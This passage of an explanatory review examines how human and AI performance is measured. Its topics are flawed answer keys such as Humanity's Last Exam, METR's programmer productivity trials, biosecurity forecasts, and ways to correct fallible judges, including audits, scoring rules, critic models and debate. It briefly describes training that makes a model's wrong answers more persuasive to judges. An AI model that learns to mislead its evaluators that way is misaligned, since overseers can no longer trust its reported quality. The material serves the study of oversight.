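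Romero and colleagues would instead put each question on a scale that shows how many people in the world could answer it:

level = −log_B(p)

Here p is the share of the world's population who would succeed, and B is the base of the scale. If B is 10, a question that one person in ten could answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a thousand could answer is at level 3. Success becomes ten times rarer with each level in any subject, so an evaluator could compare a model's level in arithmetic with its level in history. Romero and colleagues estimate B separately for each ability.

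Nobody has tested a representative sample of the world's population. Romero and colleagues therefore give a language model one group's test results and demographic details and ask it to estimate how everyone else would have done, so the resulting baseline rests partly on the model's estimates. They checked the method by predicting a full sample's results from those of smaller groups within it, and the best version had low errors. But everyone in those samples had taken a test, and the method is hardest to check for people whom testers rarely reach, who are the reason for extrapolating.

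Comparisons also go out of date on the AI side. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined thousands of papers that evaluate language models and found that the typical paper used models well behind the best available at the time. Roughly half the abstracts nevertheless drew conclusions about "AI" in general, and fewer than a fifth of the full papers included the date of testing. A careful 2024 measurement of doctors' performance may still hold in 2026, but a claim that doctors outperform AI probably won't if it was based on an old or cheap model.

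### Experts who write the answer key

Many tests have no human baseline but still depend on human judgment, because experts wrote the answers that count as correct. If some of those answers are wrong, a test-taker's score is

score = (1 − k) × a + k × m

where k is the share of questions with a wrong key, a is the test-taker's accuracy on the other questions, and m is how often the test-taker gives the same wrong answer as the key. Suppose 10% of the key is wrong. The table compares a perfect answerer, a strong AI and a group of experts who learned the subject from the same textbooks as the people who wrote the key.

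| | Perfect answerer | Strong AI | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers where the key is right (a) | 100% | 95% | 80% |
| Right answers where the key is wrong | 100% | 95% | 30% |
| Same mistake as the key (m) | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| True accuracy | 100% | 95% | 75% |
| Score on the test | 90% | 85.5% | 78% |

A perfect answerer loses 10 points on questions where the answer key is wrong. The experts gain 3 points because they make some of the same mistakes as the people who wrote the key. The AI's true lead over the experts is 20 points, but its measured lead is only 7.5.

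An AI may share the key writer's mistakes, since it learned from much the same books. If 10% of the answer key is wrong, anyone who scores above 90% must have agreed with it on some questions where it is wrong. A score close to 100% may therefore partly reflect false beliefs shared with the key writer, or answers the test-taker had already seen.

Errors in an answer key also distort measurements of calibration. If 10% of the key is wrong, someone who answers every question correctly with 100% confidence will seem overconfident by 10 points. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected version of the AI benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, estimates how much such errors have biased reported accuracy and calibration.

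*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions by subject specialists. In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for scientific research, audited the chemistry and biology questions using human reviewers and AI. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the audit found about 29% had answers that were incorrect or misleading according to published research. The exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully.

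Scale AI, which had created the exam with the Center for AI Safety, responded with its own check, found an error rate of 18%, and revised the paper to say so. Someone who knew every true answer could score at most about 82% if 18% of the key were wrong, and 71% if 29% were wrong. The second limit is rougher because a "misleading" answer is not always false. The two audits also show that finding errors in a key takes judgment, and that auditors can be wrong too.

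Keeping only the questions that AI models fail can make a test's small error rate much larger. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, of which 30 have a wrong answer key, and the organisers keep only those that current models fail. If the models know the true answer to 70% of the questions, they will answer 679 of the 970 good ones correctly, leaving 291. They will rarely match a wrong key, so nearly all 30 bad questions will remain. The share of wrong keys rises from 3% to about 9%. *Humanity's Last Exam* screened its questions in this way, so its organisers had particular reason to check whether a question that every model failed was difficult or had a wrong key.

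The audits count errors but don't measure how sure the question writers felt, so they cannot show whether the writers were overconfident. Writers who had doubts could not have recorded them, because an answer key presents every answer as certain.

### Estimates of how much time AI saves

The best-known check on estimates of human performance is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. To judge how much time AI saves them, people have to estimate how long they would have taken without it. The study compared such estimates with the results of an experiment.

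Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 real tasks on large software projects for $150 an hour. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and a typical task took about two hours. For each task, they first forecast how long it would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

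Becker and colleagues measured the effect as

S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1

A negative value means that AI saved time. The table applies each estimate to a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| | S | Time with AI allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Programmers' forecast beforehand | −24% | 76 minutes |
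| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 119 minutes |

After finishing the study, the programmers still believed that AI had made them faster. On average, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%, but the measured result was a 19% increase. With only 16 people, the measurement is imprecise, and the 95% interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, but even the lower end is far from a 20% saving. The outside experts received details of the projects and could earn up to $50 for an accurate forecast, yet they were further off than the programmers.

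A programmer does each task only once, so she never sees how long it would have taken the other way. She may also remember the code that AI wrote in seconds more clearly than the time she spent correcting it. Whatever the reason, experience barely changed the programmers' estimates. The ChatGPT users who solved logic problems in Fernandes and colleagues' study also finished without learning how well they had done.

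Nobody asked the programmers how certain they were of their estimates, so they may have been wrong without being overconfident. The experiment does show that a user's impression of working faster is poor evidence that AI saved time.

Becker and colleagues don't generalise the slowdown to other programmers. The programmers in the study knew their projects very well, and the projects had strict standards, which both leave less for AI to add. Earlier experiments with more artificial tasks had found time savings of 21% and 56%. The programmers also reported their own working times, although the researchers could use screen recordings to check some of what they did. The researchers examined 20 features of the study that might explain the slowdown and found evidence that five had contributed.

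### The follow-up trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, more than 800 tasks and 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part before. METR (2026) reports that AI reduced working time by 18% for the returning programmers and by 4% for the new ones. Both 95% intervals include no effect, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning group and from 15% less to 9% more for the new one.

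METR calls these figures unreliable, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More programmers than before refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Suppose a programmer has 100 tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for 30 of them and doesn't change the time for the rest. AI then saves 15% of her total time. If she holds back 20 of those 30 tasks from an experiment, it includes 80 tasks, of which AI halves the time for only 10, and measures a saving of about 6%.

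The trial had other problems. METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged people from working without AI. Some programmers ran several AI agents at once and did other work while they waited, so they could not easily say how long a task had taken. Some were less likely to finish a task if they were randomly assigned to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

METR thinks AI was probably saving programmers more time by early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much more. The argument about missing tasks is plausible, but it depends on programmers being able to tell which tasks AI speeds up most. In the first trial, they were wrong about whether AI sped up their work at all. METR also relies partly on conversations with participants, though it warns that participants' estimates of their own speed can be quite unreliable.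 The follow-up is therefore better evidence that programmers had come to depend on AI than of how much faster it made them.

### Forecasts of AI in biology

The programmers and the outside experts overrated AI. Specialists in biology have made the opposite mistake as well.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records. The median respondent expected AI to match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test after 2030, according to the study's published summary, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. When the researchers ran the comparison with real teams, they found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the best team by April 2025.

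The error mattered because the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if AI reached this level. Anyone who assumed that AI would take five years to get there would have planned for a 0.3% risk when the experts' own estimates already implied 1.5%.

The test measures answers to written questions, but working with viruses also takes practical skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether AI could supply that skill. In the study, 153 people with very little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt basic tasks involved in producing a virus. A random half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of summer 2025. Nobody taught either group how to do the work. The main measure was the share who completed three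 core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 people to forecast the result. They were 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", whose past predictions had been unusually accurate. The forecasts in the table are medians.

| Share completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
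|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' forecast | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Measured result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The typical forecaster expected AI to more than double the success rate, but it made no significant difference. The forecasters also expected too much of people without AI, though this error is less certain because five successes among 76 people are compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 15%. The general forecast of 12% falls within that range, but the virologists' 30% does not. The forecast of 27% for people with AI is also well outside the plausible range for that group, roughly 2% to 13%.

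Virologists may have done worst because tasks they perform every week no longer seem hard to them. But there were only 17 virologists, and the difference between them and the other forecasters was not statistically significant. Parry and colleagues caution against drawing firm conclusions about expertise from a single trial.

AI may still have helped people in the trial. In the group with AI, 69% managed to grow cells, compared with 55% in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with AI also got further on nearly every intermediate step. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. AI was least useful for assembling DNA, where it often gave people incorrect sequences and materials.

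The benefit was much larger on written and computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Experts who had seen AI outperform virologists on a written test may have assumed that its advantage would carry over to the laboratory. That would explain how specialists could underrate AI on a test and overrate its help with practical work.

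Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, and those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. METR's programmers also lowered their estimate of AI's help after using it, but only slightly. The novices may have had clearer evidence of failure, because cells either grow or die, whereas programmers can't tell from a finished program how long it would have taken without AI.

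In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's organisers warns that such experiments may underestimate how much AI can help people in practice. Participants may have needed more time to learn to use it well, and 40% never showed it a picture of their work. The models also become outdated quickly, since companies released four new leading ones during the trial.

After learning the result, the forecasters lowered their expectations for future trials. Their median forecast for people with AI in a 2026 repeat was 7%, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5%. In a group of 77, only a result of exactly five successes falls in that range, so one more or one fewer would put the result outside it, even if newer models made no difference. The range measures the forecasters' agreement rather than their confidence, and it would be a poor guide to how far the next result might be from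 7%.

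## Correcting for overconfident judges

Evaluators can respond to fallible judges by measuring their errors, changing how they report doubt, helping them or replacing them. Some of these remedies make verdicts more accurate, while others only help the evaluator decide how far to trust the verdicts.

### Audits with known answers

In an audit, the evaluator mixes items with known answers into a judge's ordinary work. The results give s and f, the shares of correct and wrong answers that the judge approves. Rearranging the approval formula, A = p·s + (1 − p)·f, then gives the share of all answers that are truly correct:

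p = (A − f) / (s − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening, where a test misses some sick people and flags some healthy ones. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for AI models that grade other models' answers, and the algebra is the same for human judges.

This calculation uses the earlier training example, with s = 0.8 and an approval rate of 75.1% after training, and the two values of f that Wen and colleagues measured.

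| When the developer measured f | f | Estimated share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.467 | 0.284 / 0.333 = 85% |
| After training | 0.702 | 0.049 / 0.098 = 50% |

The judges' verdicts are the same in both rows, but only the second estimate is right. Developers therefore have to repeat audits on the current model.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, prove that an old audit of a judge stays valid if the judge's approval depends only on whether an answer is correct. Training that makes errors more persuasive breaks this condition, and so can switching to a different model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives an example in which AI graders judged two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but when both models shared one audit,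 the corrected scores put Gemma 3 behind by 33 points with one grader and 22 with another. The graders were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma 3 than for Qwen 2.5.

The correction also becomes noisy as f approaches s, because it divides by the difference between them. If the measured approval rate is off by one point, the estimate moves by 3 points when f is 0.467 and by 10 points when f is 0.702. The audit's own sampling error grows in the same way. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the estimate as

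[A(1 − A)/n + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²

where n is the number of ordinary verdicts, m₀ the number of known wrong answers and m₁ the number of known correct ones. With plenty of ordinary verdicts and half the answers correct, an estimate within 10 points either way needs about 700 known answers when f is 0.467. It needs about 7,400 when f is 0.702.

That is not worthwhile if experts have to produce the known answers by checking the current model's output, because they could get the same precision without the judges by checking about 100 randomly chosen answers. If half the answers are correct and a judge is wrong equally often on correct and incorrect answers, the correction saves expert time only when the judge is right more than about 85% of the time.

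Fiedler recommends a different estimate, which starts from the answers that experts have checked:

p = (share correct in the checked sample) + λ × (approval rate overall − approval rate in the checked sample)

The evaluator chooses λ to reduce the noise, and λ falls towards zero when the judge is uninformative. In the biology example, this method correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but the estimated lead of about 14 points was too large.

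Very small audits can produce impossible estimates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tested whether AI-recommended items existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, it had only three known failures for auditing the AI grader, and three of the four corrected estimates fell below zero. The labelling form also showed people the grader's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this would have drawn them towards agreeing with it. People who prepare known answers should not see the verdicts they are auditing.

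Even a perfect correction fixes only the average. In the same study, the grader made 24 errors, but 8 went one way and 16 the other, so they shifted the overall rate by only 4 points. A developer who trains on individual verdicts would still train on all 24 errors.

### Paying judges to state their real confidence

An audit can also record how sure judges are, and a proper scoring rule gives them a reason to answer honestly. Suppose a judge states confidence c that a verdict is right, and the evaluator pays

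$10 × [1 − (c − y)²]

where y is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. This is the Brier score turned into a payment.

| Stated confidence | Pay if right | Pay if wrong | Average pay with a 60% chance of being right | Average pay with a 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $7.50 | $7.50 | $7.50 | $7.50 |
| 60% | $8.40 | $6.40 | **$7.60** | $7.90 |
| 75% | $9.38 | $4.38 | $7.38 | **$8.13** |
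| 100% | $10.00 | $0 | $6.00 | $7.50 |

In each of the last two columns, the judge earns the most by stating the true probability. By contrast, Wen and colleagues' payments for judging programs rewarded judges for claiming certainty even when they were guessing.

The incentive against small exaggerations is weak. A judge who claims 75% instead of 60% loses only 22 cents on average, which most people would not notice without feedback. A scoring rule also encourages judges to report what they believe, even if the belief is wrong. A teacher who feels 80% sure will report 80%, although such verdicts are right only half the time.

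Fernandes and colleagues paid participants for accurate self-assessment, but the participants still overestimated their scores. A scoring rule therefore seems better suited to people who exaggerate their confidence than to people who are sincerely overconfident. The evaluator also needs to know some of the answers, although paying judges based on a random sample of hidden audit items would keep the incentive without checking every verdict.

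### Letting judges say they can't tell

A "can't tell" option lets judges withhold a verdict. Suppose a right verdict earns one point, a wrong one loses k points and "can't tell" earns nothing. A judge should then answer only if the chance of being right is above k / (1 + k). The option helps least with the most overconfident judges, because they overestimate that chance and answer when they should choose "can't tell". For example, if a wrong verdict loses three points, the threshold is 75%. A judge who feels 80% sure but is right only 60% of the time will answer, and will lose 0.6 points per verdict on average.

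Judges may also rarely use an "unclear" option. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), law students checked debt-collection cases that a Los Angeles court had decided without hearing from the debtor. The students marked each legal condition as satisfied, not satisfied or unclear, and chose "unclear" 11 times in 8,400 annotations. Yet pairs of students disagreed about 12% of the time on a requirement concerning the date of the last payment. Some of them may have misread a document without feeling any doubt, in which case the "unclear" option could not have helped.

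How evaluators score the option to abstain also matters. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's fact-checking trials, in which raters could answer "Can't confidently assess". The researchers told raters to avoid this answer and counted it as wrong. That is reasonable for measuring accuracy, but it gives no credit to raters who correctly recognise that they can't judge a claim.

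An evaluator can instead collect a verdict on everything and discard the least confident ones. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, with people who had read a debate between two AI models arguing for opposite answers. The judges were right 61.3% of the time overall. Verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time but made up only 27.6% of the total. The rest were right about 56% of the time, so discarding them would have lost little information, but it would have left the evaluator without a usable verdict on nearly three quarters of the items.

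### Giving better judges more weight

When several people judge the same item, a simple majority treats them as equally good. If their errors are unrelated and both answers are equally likely beforehand, the best weight for a judge with accuracy q is

w = ln(q / (1 − q))

Suppose one judge is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. Their weights are 2.2, 0.4 and 0.4, so the first judge outvotes the other two and the group is right 90% of the time. A simple majority would be right 79% of the time. Now suppose the evaluator calculates the weights from stated confidence instead of accuracy, and the weaker judges claim 95% while the stronger one claims 80%. The weaker judges then outvote the stronger one whenever they agree with each other, and the group's accuracy falls to 79%, the same as a simple majority.

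In Carro and colleagues' trial, a weighted vote of human judges was right 65.3% of the time and an ordinary vote 62.5%. In panels of AI judges, the researchers weighted each vote by the judge's stated confidence, and they presumably did the same for people. The percentages are consistent with 72 groups, which would mean the weighted vote was right in only two more groups than the ordinary vote. This result gives little reason to prefer confidence weights, and this comparison does not test weights based on measured accuracy.

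Indirect evidence favours weighting judges by their measured accuracy, since Russell and colleagues picked experts with a short test, and the people they picked could detect AI text. But one person's score on a short test is noisy. On 20 known items, a judge whose true accuracy is 75% will often score between 65% and 85%, so an evaluator should make the weights somewhat more equal.

Shared errors limit how much voting can improve accuracy. In Jain and colleagues' study, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority of five or six ratings was right 80.6% of the time. If the raters' errors had been unrelated, a majority vote of five would have been right about 90% of the time.

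### Critic models and debate in 2024

Two experiments from 2024 shaped later work on AI help for judges, though developers have long since replaced the models involved. In the first, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 to criticise code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs and described them, then rated critiques partly by whether they mentioned those bugs. The researchers trained the critic to write critiques that contractors would rate highly.

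Contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases on code with naturally occurring errors. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. They wrote more complete reviews with the model's help than alone.

The critic also reported more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than people did, and people working with it fell in between. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more false alarms, and McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance between the two would produce the best training data.

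They also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second contractor who saw the critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. This comparison makes the critic look better than it is, because the 24% covers only answers where it reported a problem, and some contractors may have accepted a false alarm. The experiments measured which problems people found but not how sure they were that they had found them all.

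The second experiment tested debate. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked human judges questions about stories they could not read. Two copies of a model with access to the story argued for different answers over three rounds. Software marked quotations that matched the text, so judges knew which were genuine. Judges were right 60% of the time without help, 78% after questioning a single AI adviser who argued for a randomly assigned answer, and 88% with debate.

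When Khan and colleagues made the models more persuasive, AI judges became more accurate in debates but less accurate with a single adviser. A persuasive adviser who is wrong has no opponent to produce the missing quotation, as a debater does.

Debate raised the human judges' accuracy more than their confidence, leaving them underconfident. In debates without questions from the judge, discarding verdicts below 75% confidence left verdicts on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were right. About 77% of the discarded verdicts must have been right too, so discarding them removed many correct answers. The judges had been trained and selected, and the quotation checker gave them a reliable source of evidence that many real disputes lack.

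### Newer trials of AI help

Later trials used harder conditions, and their results are more mixed. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about the disease. Debate between two copies of GPT-4o raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser that was right half the time, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

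Judges' confidence was also better calibrated after debate. Their final Brier score was 0.231, compared with 0.335 with a single adviser. Answering "50%" to every claim would score 0.25, so judges did worse than that with the adviser and only slightly better after debate. They were still overconfident in both conditions, especially when they were more than 80% sure.

Carro and colleagues used a newer debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and unfamiliar scientific topics such as mirror life. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but did not improve with a single adviser. The rise was statistically significant, but the initial accuracy was unusually low, and with roughly 90 judges, 57.6% is not clearly above the 50% expected from guessing. Discussion between judges after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

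Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied a situation closer to ordinary chatbot use, where people know that the AI is right most of the time. The forms of help they tested gave no overall advantage, but arguments for both answers improved accuracy when GPT-4 was wrong. In a second study, people researched GPT-4's answers online, some with guidance from the model. After doing so, both groups were more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. Checking can therefore add to overconfidence, for example if people mostly look for evidence that agrees with what they have just read.

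Human raters may judge more accurately when the AI shows them evidence without its own opinion. Jain and colleagues tested nine kinds of help on sentences their AI fact-checker was unsure about. Raters were right 69.3% of the time without help and 73.3% of the time when they saw only the search results and selected quotations. When they also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did better where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong, with no reliable gain overall. A single round of debate did not help either.

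Quotations no longer helped on the difficult sentences once the pool of raters had more practice. By then, unaided accuracy across the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate. These trials measured how far people followed the AI, which is related to confidence but not the same.

Worledge and colleagues found a benefit even though their assistant gave verdicts. In a controlled trial with 66 law students, those who saw its recommendations, with links to the relevant passages, were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster. The gains were largest for legal requirements that involved a long search through the documents. A court file averages about 55 pages, so a link to the right page saves work whether or not the reader trusts the recommendation. Fact-checkers on the open web don't have a fixed set of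 documents to search, which may explain some of the difference between the two trials.

### Tests, proofs and AI graders

Tests and formal proofs remove the judge from part of the task. A program's tests check only the inputs that somebody tried, whereas a proof checked in Lean covers every case. But somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician or engineer intended. For a long proof, that person reads a few definitions and a theorem instead of thousands of pages, though an overconfident reader can still misread the definitions or the theorem.

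AI graders can judge almost anything, including answers that no test covers. Jain and colleagues' fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, much more often than a typical human rater. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed with the majority. This was fairly well calibrated, so they could use it to decide which sentences people should check.

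The grader's confidence was 62% or lower on 280 of the 1,918 sentences. On those 280, the grader was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority of human raters was right 71.3% of the time. Sending these sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and giving the people quotations raised it to 91.3%. Some of the second gain may have come from practice, since people who had taken part in earlier rounds could join again.

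Other AI graders have been much less reliable. In Fiedler's biology test, the difference between s and f was as low as 0.09, where zero would mean that a grader approves right and wrong answers equally often. *TASTE* found a similar weakness in AI judgments of research proposals.

AI graders can also be overconfident. Carro and colleagues set up panels of three or seven AI judges and instructed some of them to hold a false belief about the topic. In panels made up of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, outvoted judges reported an average confidence of 78.7 out of 100 when their belief was wrong and 81.5 when it was right. Their stated confidence therefore barely distinguished right beliefs from wrong ones, though the false beliefs were artificial, so the figures may not apply to ordinary grading. Moving from three judges to seven did not significantly improve accuracy, but discussion helped panels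 of seven that mixed different models.

Evidence on whether AI graders favour their own output is mixed. *ACT as Human* (2025) cites research that found such a bias, and reports that AI-labelled data improved when one model criticised another's work instead of its own. The catalogue study found no favouritism. Its grader came from the same company as one of the four models it graded, but its net error was 4.1 points on that model's items and 3.9 points on the others. The grader did not see which model had produced each item, and looking up a title depends less on taste than rating an essay does.

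### Choosing a remedy when the answers are unknown

The table compares the remedies. Its last column matters most for work that people cannot yet verify, such as new research.

| Remedy | Main cost | Strength of the evidence | When no answers are known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit and correction | Expert checks for each new model | Exact in theory, fragile with weak judges | Impossible |
| Proper scoring rules | Checking the items that determine pay | Proven to reward honesty, doubtful as a cure for sincere overconfidence | Impossible |
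| "Can't tell" options | Fewer verdicts | Confident verdicts were more accurate in two debate trials, but judges may not use the option | Usable, with an untested threshold |
| Weights from measured accuracy | Testing every judge | Sound in theory, mostly indirect in practice | Only if skill carries over from other questions |
| Critics and cited evidence | Running another model, sorting out false alarms | Several trials with gains that depended on the task and on practice | Usable, with unknown benefit |
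| Debate | More reading for each verdict | Gains in three human trials, none in Jain and colleagues' short version | Usable, with unknown benefit |
| Tests and proofs | Writing tests or formal statements | Very strong for what they cover | Usable if someone can specify success |
| AI graders | Little per verdict, plus regular audits | From near chance to better than typical raters | Usable, with unknown errors |

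Without known answers, an approval rate of 75% is compatible with almost any share of correct answers. Evaluators can still test a method on other questions, which they can answer, and assume it works on the ones they can't. Khan and colleagues did something similar when they hid the story from their judges. The assumption is weakest for models that know more than any available expert, because their mistakes may differ from those in the test.

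Another option is to plant errors, as the *British Medical Journal* did to test its reviewers. This gives an estimate of f without an answer key, though estimating s still requires work known to be correct. Planted errors may also differ from real ones. McAleese and colleagues found that people had more trouble spotting inserted bugs than errors an earlier rater had caught. Neither set includes the natural errors that everyone missed.
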